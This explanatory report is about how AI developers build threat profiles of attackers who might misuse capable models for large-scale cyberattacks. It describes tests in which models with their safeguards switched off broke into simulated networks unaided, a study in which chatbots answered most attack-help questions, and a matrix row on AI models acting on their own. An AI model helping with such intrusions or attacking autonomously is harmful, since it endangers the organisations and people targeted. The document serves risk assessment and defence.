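# Threat profiles for AI-enabled large-scale cyberattacks: who would misuse a capable model, and how developers plan for them

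## What is a threat profile, and why does an AI developer need one?

A threat profile is a structured description of a type of threat actor (or attacker), meaning a person, group or state that might carry out a cyberattack. It covers their goals, skills, resources, access to tools and systems, and typical behavior. Security staff write threat profiles to decide how to defend a company or a ministry. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, write them to work out who might misuse a model and how much harm that misuse could do.

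Testing what a model can do is no substitute for a threat profile, as a result from December 2026 illustrates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model can attempt an intrusion without harming anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the hardest range in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the one AISI used in April, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a quickest run of 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated computing cost of $50.

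An amateur with access to a model this capable could break into a fairly well-defended network for the price of a meal out. But AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and an amateur using the public version would face them. The amateur would also have to choose a victim and turn the break-in into money or damage, which the test did not cover. A criminal group that already breaks into companies for ransom would mainly gain cheap labour. It could then attack more victims a month, provided that its limit is breaking in and not, say, collecting the money. For a major state's intelligence service, a single break-in is routine, and the goal is usually to stay inside unnoticed. The test is least informative about this because, as Thesis9 points out, no security team was watching the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. According to *AI models crack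 AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously enough to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### Uplift, marginal risk and baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than without it. It depends on both the attacker and the model, so the same model can give a novice a great deal of uplift and an expert hardly any.

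Marginal risk, by contrast, is the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces, as defined in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wants developers to take into account the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. A new model can therefore give large uplift but add almost no marginal risk if an equally good one is free to download. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of such open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* notes. Once weights have spread, NIST warns, a developer has very few ways to roll back the release, so each such release changes the baseline for every later model.

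A baseline is the estimated level of attacks and harm when AI gives attackers no significant help. Marginal comparisons need one because, if each developer compares its model only with the last release, ten small increases can add up to a large one that doesn't appear in any single assessment. A baseline that excludes AI's effects is getting harder to find. NIST suggests starting from the current cost of a given kind of cybercrime, but that cost already includes whatever AI has contributed.

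### The stages of an attack, and what counts as large-scale

Security analysts call the sequence of stages in an attack a kill chain. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides it into seven. The attacker scans the target, gets in, secures a stable presence, obtains credentials such as passwords, raises their level of access, moves laterally (from one compromised machine to others in the same network) and reaches the objective, typically control of the whole domain. Other versions divide the stages differently. This matters for AI because, as NIST observes, harming the public often requires completing a whole chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. An attacker who gets excellent help with six stages but lacks the skill for the seventh still fails, and which stage that is depends on the attacker.

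MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts observed behaviour into tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as lateral movement, and lists the techniques attackers have used to pursue each one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) call it the industry standard for describing attackers in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. Analysts can use its shared vocabulary to compare groups, and developers can use it to see which behaviours their tests leave out. Because the catalogue is based on observed behaviour, it is a weaker guide to anything that AI makes possible for the first time.

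A large-scale cyberattack is one that harms many organisations, disrupts critical infrastructure such as power or water, or costs billions of dollars. This boundary is a convention. NIST's guidance on cyber misuse sets no financial threshold and instead lists kinds of outcome, such as disruption of critical infrastructure or large-scale theft of intellectual property. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests working from past catastrophes and names the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, which spread through companies around the world in 2017. Both were worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, and NIST notes that worms caused several of the costliest attacks in history. Many small attacks can also add up to harm on this scale. Ten thousand ordinary extortions may cost as much as one catastrophe, but they suggest a threat profile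 of many moderately skilled attackers, while the catastrophe might need only one who is unusually able or reckless.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

The phrase "threat model" has different meanings in security and AI policy. In security, a threat model describes who might attack a particular target, such as a hospital or a piece of software, how they might do it, and what defences protect the target. A typical example in NIST's list of drafts is a threat model of the workflow for sequencing genomic data. In AI policy, a threat model describes how a capability leads to harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes the work as anticipating how various threat actors might use frontier AI to achieve harmful outcomes and mapping the paths to those outcomes.

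A security analyst starts with a known target and works out who might attack it, whereas an AI developer starts with a model and has to work out who might misuse it and against whom. The developer's task is harder in at least one respect, because a hospital's security team can inspect and repair its own network, but a developer cannot do this for every network its users might attack. Developers also cannot simply adopt analysts' methods of calculation, since existing frameworks for assessing cyber risk, as NIST acknowledges, mostly deal with the risk to a single organisation. Analysts' descriptions of attackers are easier to reuse, and NIST encourages developers to take their groupings of attackers from the defenders who already maintain them.

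NIST uses "threat profile" more broadly than the usual sense of a description of an attacker. Its glossary definition covers the malicious task, the actors who might attempt it, the ways they could use the model, and how harm would result, which is close to a full threat model as the term is used in AI policy.

### Capability, adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco Systems, argue against inferring risk from test scores. They point out that risk analysts identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how serious its consequences will be. A capability test covers the first step and part of the second, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it doesn't show whether they will adopt the tool or what they could do with it. They say adoption depends on whether AI cuts costs, lets an attacker work on many victims at once, requires little skill, and leaves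 the attacker no easier to detect. Impact depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

Their best example is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such messages cheaply and well, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. If that explanation is right, phishing was limited by access to places to host the fraud, and better prose helped the fraudsters little. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that slow adoption of language models would also fit the figures. They also cite Cormac Herley's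 argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Testing how convincing a model's emails are would not show how useful the model is to those scammers.

They then worked through a case of their own, the use of a chatbot as an assistant during an attack. They wrote 100 technical questions based on ATT&CK techniques, each asking for one small piece of help, and ran the set five times on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90 to 99% of the requests. Claude answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate despite the high compliance rates, because the assistants sped up known techniques without allowing attacks on a far larger scale, and because a user needed technical knowledge to benefit from the answers. They also doubted that refusals could solve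 the problem, because many of the questions have innocent uses and it is hard to tell whether one is malicious without knowing more about who is asking.

The study's questions didn't cover initial access or lateral movement, the grading relied partly on matching strings of text, and the "moderate" verdict rests on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's judgement, not on a measurement. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Zero Energy goes far beyond anything the study tried. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected their verdict to change if, for instance, someone automated the later stages of a ransomware attack and released the tool openly. Their questions about adoption and impact still apply to newer models, and the Zero Energy test addresses very few of them, though its $50 estimate is an exception. They recommend that testers report costs alongside scores, because a cheap enough attack can make it worthwhile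 to rob victims who weren't worth the trouble before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, so researchers should test broadly and treat high scores as an early warning. They reply that researchers with limited time must still set priorities. The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025. In April 2026 AISI had only just seen a model complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and by December two models had solved a much harder one. At that pace, evidence that attackers have adopted a capability may arrive too late for a developer to act on it. Scores can also be too low. Booz Allen argues that testing a model in isolation materially understates the risk, because attackers combine the model with tools and other software. The firm has a commercial interest in alarm about cyberattacks,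 but Lukošiūtė and Swanda make much the same point, that an attacker may build better software around a model than the testers did.

### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's draft AI 800-1 turns these considerations into a voluntary procedure. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft came out on 15 January 2025 with a new appendix on cyber misuse, and the comment period ran to 15 March. NIST does not appear to have finished it. The draft was still on NIST's list of current drafts in March 2026, and NIST's *Search Publications* lists no final version among the AI publications from the year to August 2026. The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, is now CAISI, and its remit includes NIST's unclassified testing of models for cyber risks. The White House has meanwhile finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing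 models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

NIST assumes that misuse risk results in part from attackers' "motivations, resources, and constraints", how people build models into products, and society's defences. To meet the first of the draft's seven objectives, a developer begins before training the model. The developer studies similar models already in use, forecasts what the new one will be able to do, and lists threat profiles. Each profile describes the actor, the chain of tasks, the tasks on which the model would help, and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates each profile's likelihood and impact, considering how many such actors exist, how willing and able they are to do harm, and what alternatives they have. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state might use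 automated discovery of software flaws quite differently, according to NIST.

Nobody can profile every hacker, so NIST's cyber appendix recommends sorting them into broad groups, first by motive and then by sophistication (formal scales for grading attackers also exist). The two main groups are state-linked hackers and profit-seeking criminals. The others are sellers of hacking tools and stolen access, politically motivated "hacktivists", and individuals who simply want to cause harm.

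For each group, the developer can then ask which of three things the model changes. Automation lets the same people attempt more attacks, attainment raises the share of attempts that succeed, and accessibility increases the number of people who can try. NIST illustrates automation with a task that takes up 20% of the time an average attacker spends on an operation. If a model takes over the whole task, each attack needs 0.8 of the former time, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the model's marginal risk is a quarter of the baseline harm. The gain depends heavily on how much of its time a group spends on the task. A group that spends 5% gains about 5%, while for one that spends 60%, output rises to two and a half times its former level. NIST adds that harm is unlikely to rise in proportion to the number of attacks, because extra victims may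 be harder to break into, while attacks that take less effort may attract more attackers.

How reliable a model must be before it is dangerous also depends on the threat profile. A low success rate is enough for an attacker who can let the model retry without penalty. Against a closely monitored network, a single failed attempt may expose the attacker, so the model must succeed nearly every time. Developers therefore need a profile to judge whether a given success rate is alarming.

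A developer could settle such questions by imitating a given attacker and seeing how far the model takes them, but NIST lists this among the main unsolved difficulties. The developer may lack a real attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and a fully realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical because it could harm real people. Cyberattacks are easier to imitate than biological ones because testers can run a model on a simulated network, though NIST considers the automated methods less mature for skills such as deceiving people. It suggests comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and making up any shortfall with deeper access to the model or an easier task. These adjustments can compensate for a lack of means but do less about motive, since salaried testers with a deadline and no fear of arrest are poor substitutes for a gang with months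 to spend and a lot to lose.

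## Which traits of an attacker go into a profile?

A developer that compares its testers with an attacker, as NIST suggests, first has to describe the attacker's skill, funding and patience. Several organisations have published vocabularies for this. All of them grade skill in some form, but they differ on whether to include motive and whether a single grade can represent all the other traits. Some were originally designed for other purposes, such as deciding how well to guard a company's secrets, which explains some of the gaps.

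### RAND's scale of operational capacity

The five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models' parameters. RAND developed the levels in consultation with security experts. Each definition compares an operation to the work of a certain number of people with certain resources, and the level's title is only an example of who might fit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reproduces the definitions and builds on them.

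| Level and title | People | Expertise | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal equipment, no access to the target |
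| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several fields, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
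| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Headcount rises tenfold at each step from OC2 upwards. Budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum, so an operation with 30 people and $3 million falls between OC3 and OC4. The dollar figures cover only the specific operation. RAND notes that a state that already owns the tools can mount an attack for much less than a newcomer. A small budget therefore doesn't always mean a weak attacker.

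RAND grades operations rather than the people who carry them out. An experienced hacker who launches completely untargeted attacks is carrying out an OC1 operation, and a capable group that puts little effort into a low-priority target is working at OC2. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. Knowing that a user belongs to a particular gang therefore isn't enough to decide which level to plan for. A developer would also need to know how much effort the gang would put into a particular attack, which could change if a model did some of the work.

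OC3 groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, robust defence against either costs about the same. That grouping suits a company planning its security budget but serves an AI developer poorly, because the two attackers would want a model's help at different stages of the attack. The employee already has access but may lack hacking skill, while the syndicate has the skill and needs the access.

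The experts RAND consulted agreed more closely on what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5, so the top two levels are harder to use with confidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless uses the whole scale to label the attackers in its risk models. In those models, AI does not consistently help attackers at the low levels more than those at the high levels, or the reverse.

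### The STIX vocabulary and Irregular's matrix

Security teams use a standard format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) to exchange threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed information about attackers. The edition of STIX 2.1 from OASIS Open (2025), the standards body that maintains the format, includes three lists that describe an attacker's type, role and sophistication.

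The thirteen types are activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation-state, private-sector, sensationalist, spy, terrorist and unknown. Many of these definitions depend on motive. A hacker breaks in for the thrill, a sensationalist wants notoriety and a disgruntled insider wants revenge. Private-sector actors sell attack tools and services, and often let their customers choose the target. An attacker can belong to several types at once.

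The seven roles divide the work of an attack. A sponsor pays for it, a director sets its goals, an agent carries it out, a malware author writes the malicious software, an infrastructure architect designs the systems it runs on, and an infrastructure operator runs them. An "independent" works alone. Roles are useful for thinking about AI because a model might replace one of these people, such as the malware author, but give the others little help.

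Sophistication has seven levels. Attackers at the "none" level run tools without understanding them and can't launch a targeted attack. "Minimal" attackers use well-known scripts, "intermediate" attackers have an IT professional's skills and use existing toolkits, and "advanced" attackers write their own tools for publicly known flaws. "Expert" attackers also exploit flaws that aren't publicly known. "Innovators" typically work in well-funded teams that discover new flaws and invent new attacks. "Strategic" attackers are states that can plant weaknesses in products during design or manufacture.

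OASIS Open keeps this list of skill levels separate from an attacker's resources because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources and an unskilled one may have those of a crime ring. The top two levels still imply resources, since an innovator is usually well funded and a strategic actor is a state. AI can also make the middle levels harder to tell apart. An intermediate attacker plans the attack but relies on others to write the malicious tools. If a model writes them instead, it is unclear whether that attacker is still intermediate or has become advanced.

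Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page matrix from an AI security company, covers both the attackers and what an AI model would do for them. RAND and OASIS Open describe only the attackers. Five of the matrix's rows are human attackers: a non-technical person, a technical non-expert, a niche expert such as a cybercrime organisation, a cybersecurity expert and a nation-state. A sixth row covers AI models acting on their own. The columns are three kinds of uplift: more expertise, more scale, and tools that a third party builds.

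According to the matrix, more expertise would let a non-technical person who already had access cause harm, and let a technical non-expert run an attack from start to finish. It would let the cybercrime organisation take on hardened targets, the cybersecurity expert run the kind of long, stealthy campaign usually associated with states, and a state find new forms of attack. Most of these entries describe something the next attacker on the list could probably do already. More scale would let the criminals carry out more fraud and targeted phishing, help the expert choose targets, and let a state run many more campaigns. For the two least skilled attackers, Irregular's entry under scale is only that they would discover that a cyberattack is an option.

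The third column of Irregular's matrix uses the phrase "automated attack tool" for every human attacker except the non-technical one, who gains access to today's best capabilities. If someone else builds and shares such a tool, its users may need hardly any skill with computers or AI. The matrix is useful for prompting discussion, but Irregular gives no cut-offs for its rows and leaves out money, time and headcount, so two people could easily put the same gang in different rows.

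### Zhang's six attributes

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes and grades each one separately. Zhang wanted a vocabulary for attackers who haven't acted yet, because catalogues such as ATT&CK describe what past attackers did. The taxonomy covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. Zhang intends it mainly for developers of open-weight models, because they can't undo a release.

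Zhang looked for capacities that help someone cause harm with AI and that recur in four sources: RAND's OC definitions, another RAND report on the biological capabilities of AI agents, an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's kill chain. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the other five attributes has five, for a total of 29 tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
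|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls their own copy of a model | Builds workflows and tools around models | Changes a model's weights | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan | Works and solves problems independently | Intuitive mastery, innovates |
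| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a cluster of 2 to 4 | About 4 to 12, informal leadership | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institutional knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built infrastructure | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
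| Time horizon (T) | Under 24 hours | 1 day to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | 1 to 6 months | Over 6 months |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI models, while hacking skill counts as domain knowledge. A veteran hacker who has only typed questions into a chatbot would get S1 and perhaps P5. Zhang also separates the infrastructure attackers already control from the money they could spend. A finished profile has one grade for each of the six attributes, and any grade can be a range if the evaluator is unsure.

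Some of the evidence behind the tiers is more relevant to hacking than the rest. For technical sophistication, Zhang adapted the STIX levels to AI and checked them against university and practitioner courses. The domain knowledge tiers draw on Stuart Dreyfus's model of how people progress from novice to expert and on Harry Collins's work on tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions can't fully convey. Researchers have applied Collins's ideas to biological weapons, where laboratory technique is a serious obstacle. A lack of tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle for hackers, who can practise on a computer at home.

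The organisational tiers come largely from Joshua Kilberg's study of terrorist groups, which covered 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below: leadership, then defined roles, then central command, then the ability to retain knowledge when individuals leave. The infrastructure tiers mark three changes: from public to restricted resources, from borrowing those resources to controlling them, and from a modest scale to a large one. The second change follows a distinction familiar to intrusion analysts between equipment an attacker owns and equipment that belongs to an intermediary.

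The main source on money is Emilie Oftedal's analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In the higher tiers, Zhang places the attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $900,000 in 2026 dollars) in F3, the ransomware group Conti in F4, and the nerve-agent programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million) in F5. Conti's figure is the group's spending over a year, while the September 2001 figure is the cost of a single plot, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary because so few records exist.

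The time tiers combine two measures that don't match, as Zhang acknowledges. One is how long American terrorists spent planning, which researchers could establish for 272 of 1,360 cases. About 5% planned for less than a day, and a fifth for no more than ten days. The other is dwell time, which is how many days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. The security firm Mandiant found a median of 14 days in 2025, with about 42% of intrusions lasting a week or less and about 12% lasting more than six months. Dwell time leaves out preparation and ends with detection, so it partly measures how alert the defenders were and may understate how long the intruder meant to stay.

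Each attribute of the attacker affects how testers design a test. If the attacker already has some expertise, testers can give the model hints on the steps such a person could manage alone, so that it doesn't fail there. If the attacker is an organised group, testers can divide the work among several people over many sessions. The attacker's funding determines the test's computing budget. Zhang cites AISI's finding that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they can process more text, which suggests that tests with small computing budgets underestimate well-funded attackers.

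### Translating OC2 into the six attributes

RAND's OC2 describes one person who is broadly capable in information security, has their own equipment but no existing access to the target, and spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on the attack. In Zhang's terms, this profile is roughly as follows.

| Attribute | What OC2 specifies | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Nothing | Unknown |
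| Prior domain knowledge | Broadly capable in information security | P4, possibly P3 |
| Organisational capacity | One person | C1 |
| Operational infrastructure | Existing personal equipment | I1 or I3 |
| Financial capacity | Up to $10,000 | F2 at the upper end |
| Time horizon | Several weeks | T3 or T4 |

Of the traits in RAND's OC2 definition, only headcount matches a tier exactly. "Several weeks" could mean three weeks, which falls in T3, or six, which falls in T4. F2 covers budgets up to $50,000, five times RAND's limit. Infrastructure is the hardest to place, because an ordinary laptop and rented servers belong in I1, while equipment that the attacker owns and has set up for hacking fits I3. I2 is for people with restricted or institutional access, which nothing in RAND's definition suggests this person has. The table also describes only the person in the definition. The capable groups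 that RAND places at OC2 when they aren't trying hard would need a higher organisational tier.

RAND's definition of an OC2 attacker doesn't specify how well the attacker uses AI. That was reasonable in a report about stealing models, because skill with AI hardly affects the theft, but the omission matters a great deal in a study of misuse. One OC2 attacker might paste error messages into a chatbot and follow its advice. Another, with the same budget and the same few weeks, might build scaffolding (the software and tools that let a model carry out many steps in a row) and let the model run overnight. A third might retrain an open-weight model for the job. If a developer reports a model's uplift "for OC2" without saying which of these attackers it means, readers can't tell whether the model makes a hacker slightly faster or much more dangerous.

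Ratings of an attacker's skill with AI are also hard to keep accurate for long. Zhang's S3 attacker builds workflows around a model, but a company or a criminal supplier could package those workflows so that an S1 user gets the same result by pressing a button. Irregular's third column covers this possibility. None of Zhang's six attributes records whether an attacker wants to use a model at all, which is part of the adoption question that Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise.

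The translation loses detail at the top of the scale too. RAND's OC5 has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of OC4. In Zhang's scheme, both last more than six months and fall in the top organisational tier, which starts at 100 people. A $1 billion OC5 operation is in the same cost tier as one costing $11 million. This hardly matters to a developer worried about criminals and amateurs, but one worried about states would find RAND's scale more informative.

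### Motive, mixed cases and vague labels

Zhang deliberately leaves out motive because the taxonomy covers only capacities. This is defensible for designing a test, since the exercise is much the same whether the imagined attacker wants money or revenge. But it leaves a large gap when estimating risk, because a professional security tester and an extortionist can have identical grades on all six attributes, and only the extortionist is likely to attack a hospital. Zhang's own examples still indicate motive in their titles, "Radicalized Graduate Researcher" and "Small Financially Motivated Criminal Group". The time attribute also depends partly on motive, since people tend to persist longer when they want the result more.

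Other schemes, such as the STIX types, include motive or willingness. RAND's estimates of which attacks are feasible at each OC level take into account whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scores users it suspects of misuse on clarity of intent as well as technical sophistication. Anthropic can see what those users type, but a developer writing a profile before release has to guess at intent.

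Mixed cases are the main argument for grading attributes separately. Each level of RAND's scale includes all the capacities of the levels below, so three former intelligence officers with $5,000 between them don't fit anywhere on it. Their expertise matches OC4, but their budget matches OC2. RAND advises readers to pick the level that fits best and adjust for the differences. This works if readers remember the adjustment, but a summary that lists only "OC2" leaves it out. Zhang's scheme would grade the same trio high on knowledge and low on money, which would make the mismatch visible. Zhang's own example is a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or equipment but deep knowledge and plenty of time.

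The drawback of this flexibility is that the tiers of the six attributes combine into 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 possible attackers. No developer can test against more than a few of them, and the taxonomy gives no way to decide which are common or dangerous. A tier can also hide differences between the attackers in it. F3 runs from $50,000 to $1 million, so a group at the top has twenty times the money of a group at the bottom.

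Labels for attackers can also cause confusion. Zhang surveyed twelve AI companies' safety policies and found unexplained terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Published schemes don't use such terms consistently either. RAND puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" at OC3, where budgets are at most $1 million, while OASIS Open applies "well-resourced" both to crime syndicates and to the intelligence organisations behind traditional spies. An "expert" in STIX can attack unknown software flaws, but Zhang's S4 "expert" can alter a model's weights and may know nothing about hacking.

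Written definitions reduce this problem without removing it, as Zhang's two worked profiles show. The criminal group has five members with "intermediate" fluency in AI, yet Zhang gives it S3, the tier called "advanced". It rents its infrastructure but gets I3, which Zhang defines as infrastructure that the attackers own and operate. The researcher, who has barely used AI beyond consumer products, gets S2, a tier for people who run their own models. If the taxonomy's designer can assign grades that are a tier off from the definitions, other evaluators will too. Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen published criteria for a good classification, but the verdicts were Zhang's own, and none of the criteria requires different evaluators to grade the same attacker the same way.

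### Should everyone use the same scheme?

Zhang argues for a shared scheme on the grounds that tests built around different attackers aren't comparable, even when their results look alike. Suppose one company recruits computer science students and finds that its model gives them large uplift, while another recruits professional hackers and finds hardly any. The second model isn't necessarily safer, because the two groups started with different levels of skill, which a reader who sees only the headline results can't know.

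Zhang compares the situation to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, for which six major agencies chose their own criteria. Their ratings correlated at between 0.38 and 0.71, and researchers attributed 38% of the divergence to differences in what the agencies had chosen to assess. The comparison only partly supports Zhang, because a common list of attributes would address only that 38%, and agencies that agree on what to measure can still measure it differently.

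To hold companies to the scheme, Zhang proposes that they publish full profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. An outside body would audit both and keep a public register, with sensitive details removed. Companies would record the profile before seeing the test results, as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance, so that nobody could choose a weaker attacker afterwards to suit the results.

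Organisations have legitimate reasons to worry about different attackers. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its users and ban them, while one that releases weights has to plan for people it can't monitor. RAND accepts that organisations develop their own threat models "and rightfully so", because they hold information they can't responsibly share. But it also sees a danger in leaving threat modelling entirely to them, since one security team's peculiar view could affect many people outside the company.

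Zhang replies that a common vocabulary doesn't require agreement about which attackers matter. One company can plan for lone amateurs and another for criminal gangs, and their disagreement is easier to see if both describe attackers in the same terms. This answers most of the objection, but a risk of false precision remains, because a row of codes looks exact even when two evaluators would have filled it in differently. Companies could reduce that risk by publishing the plain facts next to the codes. "Five people with rented servers, $100,000 and a week to spare" is easier to check than [C2, I3, F3, T2], and readers who disagree with the grades could assign their own.

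## Where does information about attackers come from?

A profile that gives a gang five members and $100,000 needs evidence for both figures, and attackers try hard to hide that evidence. Seven kinds of evidence can help support a profile. Most of it comes from people who gathered it for another purpose, such as settling an insurance claim or convicting a suspect.

| Evidence | What it shows best | Who is missing |
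|---|---|---|
| Breach statistics | Methods, motives, kinds of victim | Attackers who failed or whom nobody noticed |
| Ransom payments | Income and how gangs share it | Spies, saboteurs and extortionists whose victims refused to pay |
| Indictments and court records | Names, roles, motives, spending | People whom the police can't identify |
| Leaked chats and databases | Organisation and working habits | Groups that nobody has betrayed or hacked |
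| Underground forums | Skills, interests, attitudes to new tools | Closed groups and people who keep quiet |
| Government threat assessments | States' aims and abilities | Attackers too minor to interest an intelligence service |
| AI companies' records of banned accounts | Intent, skill with AI, tasks attempted | Undetected users and anyone running an open-weight model |

### Breach statistics and ransom payments

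The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by Verizon, an American telecoms company, draws on anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed data breaches. Ransomware, malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of the breaches.

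Verizon's figures are most useful for motive. Money was a motive in 98% of breaches at financial and insurance firms and espionage in 3%, while in education the shares were 78% and 21%. The figures probably understate espionage, since undetected spying never enters the data. Verizon's summary contains very little about attackers' skill, budget or headcount. Verizon blames the lack of detail in many cases on a "culture of secrecy" and the difficulty of investigating incidents.

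Dividing breaches by incidents doesn't give attackers' success rate. Verizon counts an event as an incident only if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset, so attacks that the victim's defences block outright don't count. An attack that knocks a website offline is usually an incident but not a breach, even if the attacker achieved their goal.

Comparisons between years are risky too. The previous edition covered 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, so the number of breaches in the sample rose by more than 80% in a year. Because the sample depends on what contributors see and pass on, crime itself may not have grown nearly that fast.

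Verizon also reports that the median attacker researched or used AI for 15 documented techniques. This figure can only cover attackers whose use of AI somebody observed, so it doesn't show what share of all attackers use AI. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known example in existing malware. Verizon acknowledges in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that the data predate the latest frontier models.

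In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and the median payment was $139,875, down from $150,000 a year earlier. Bitcoin payments are recorded publicly, so researchers can trace them if they know which addresses belong to a gang. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) did this for LockBit, a gang that leases its ransomware to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins. In May 2025 somebody hacked LockBit's management panel and published its database, which covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025.

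The database held nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses, but only 19 had ever received money. Castaño and colleagues found another 25 addresses in LockBit's negotiations with its victims, and 19 of those had received a total of 6.77 bitcoins, or about $700,000 at the exchange rate the study uses. In 16 cases, 19 to 20% of the money went to an address that LockBit apparently kept for itself, and the affiliate probably got the rest.

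This is about $37,000 per address, roughly a quarter of Verizon's median payment. Both figures could be right, because Verizon's covers many gangs and LockBit was recovering from an international police operation. But a developer's profile would look very different depending on which figure it used as the normal income from a ransom. Payment records may also become less complete, because some LockBit affiliates offered a discount of around 20% to victims who paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

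### Court records and leaked chats

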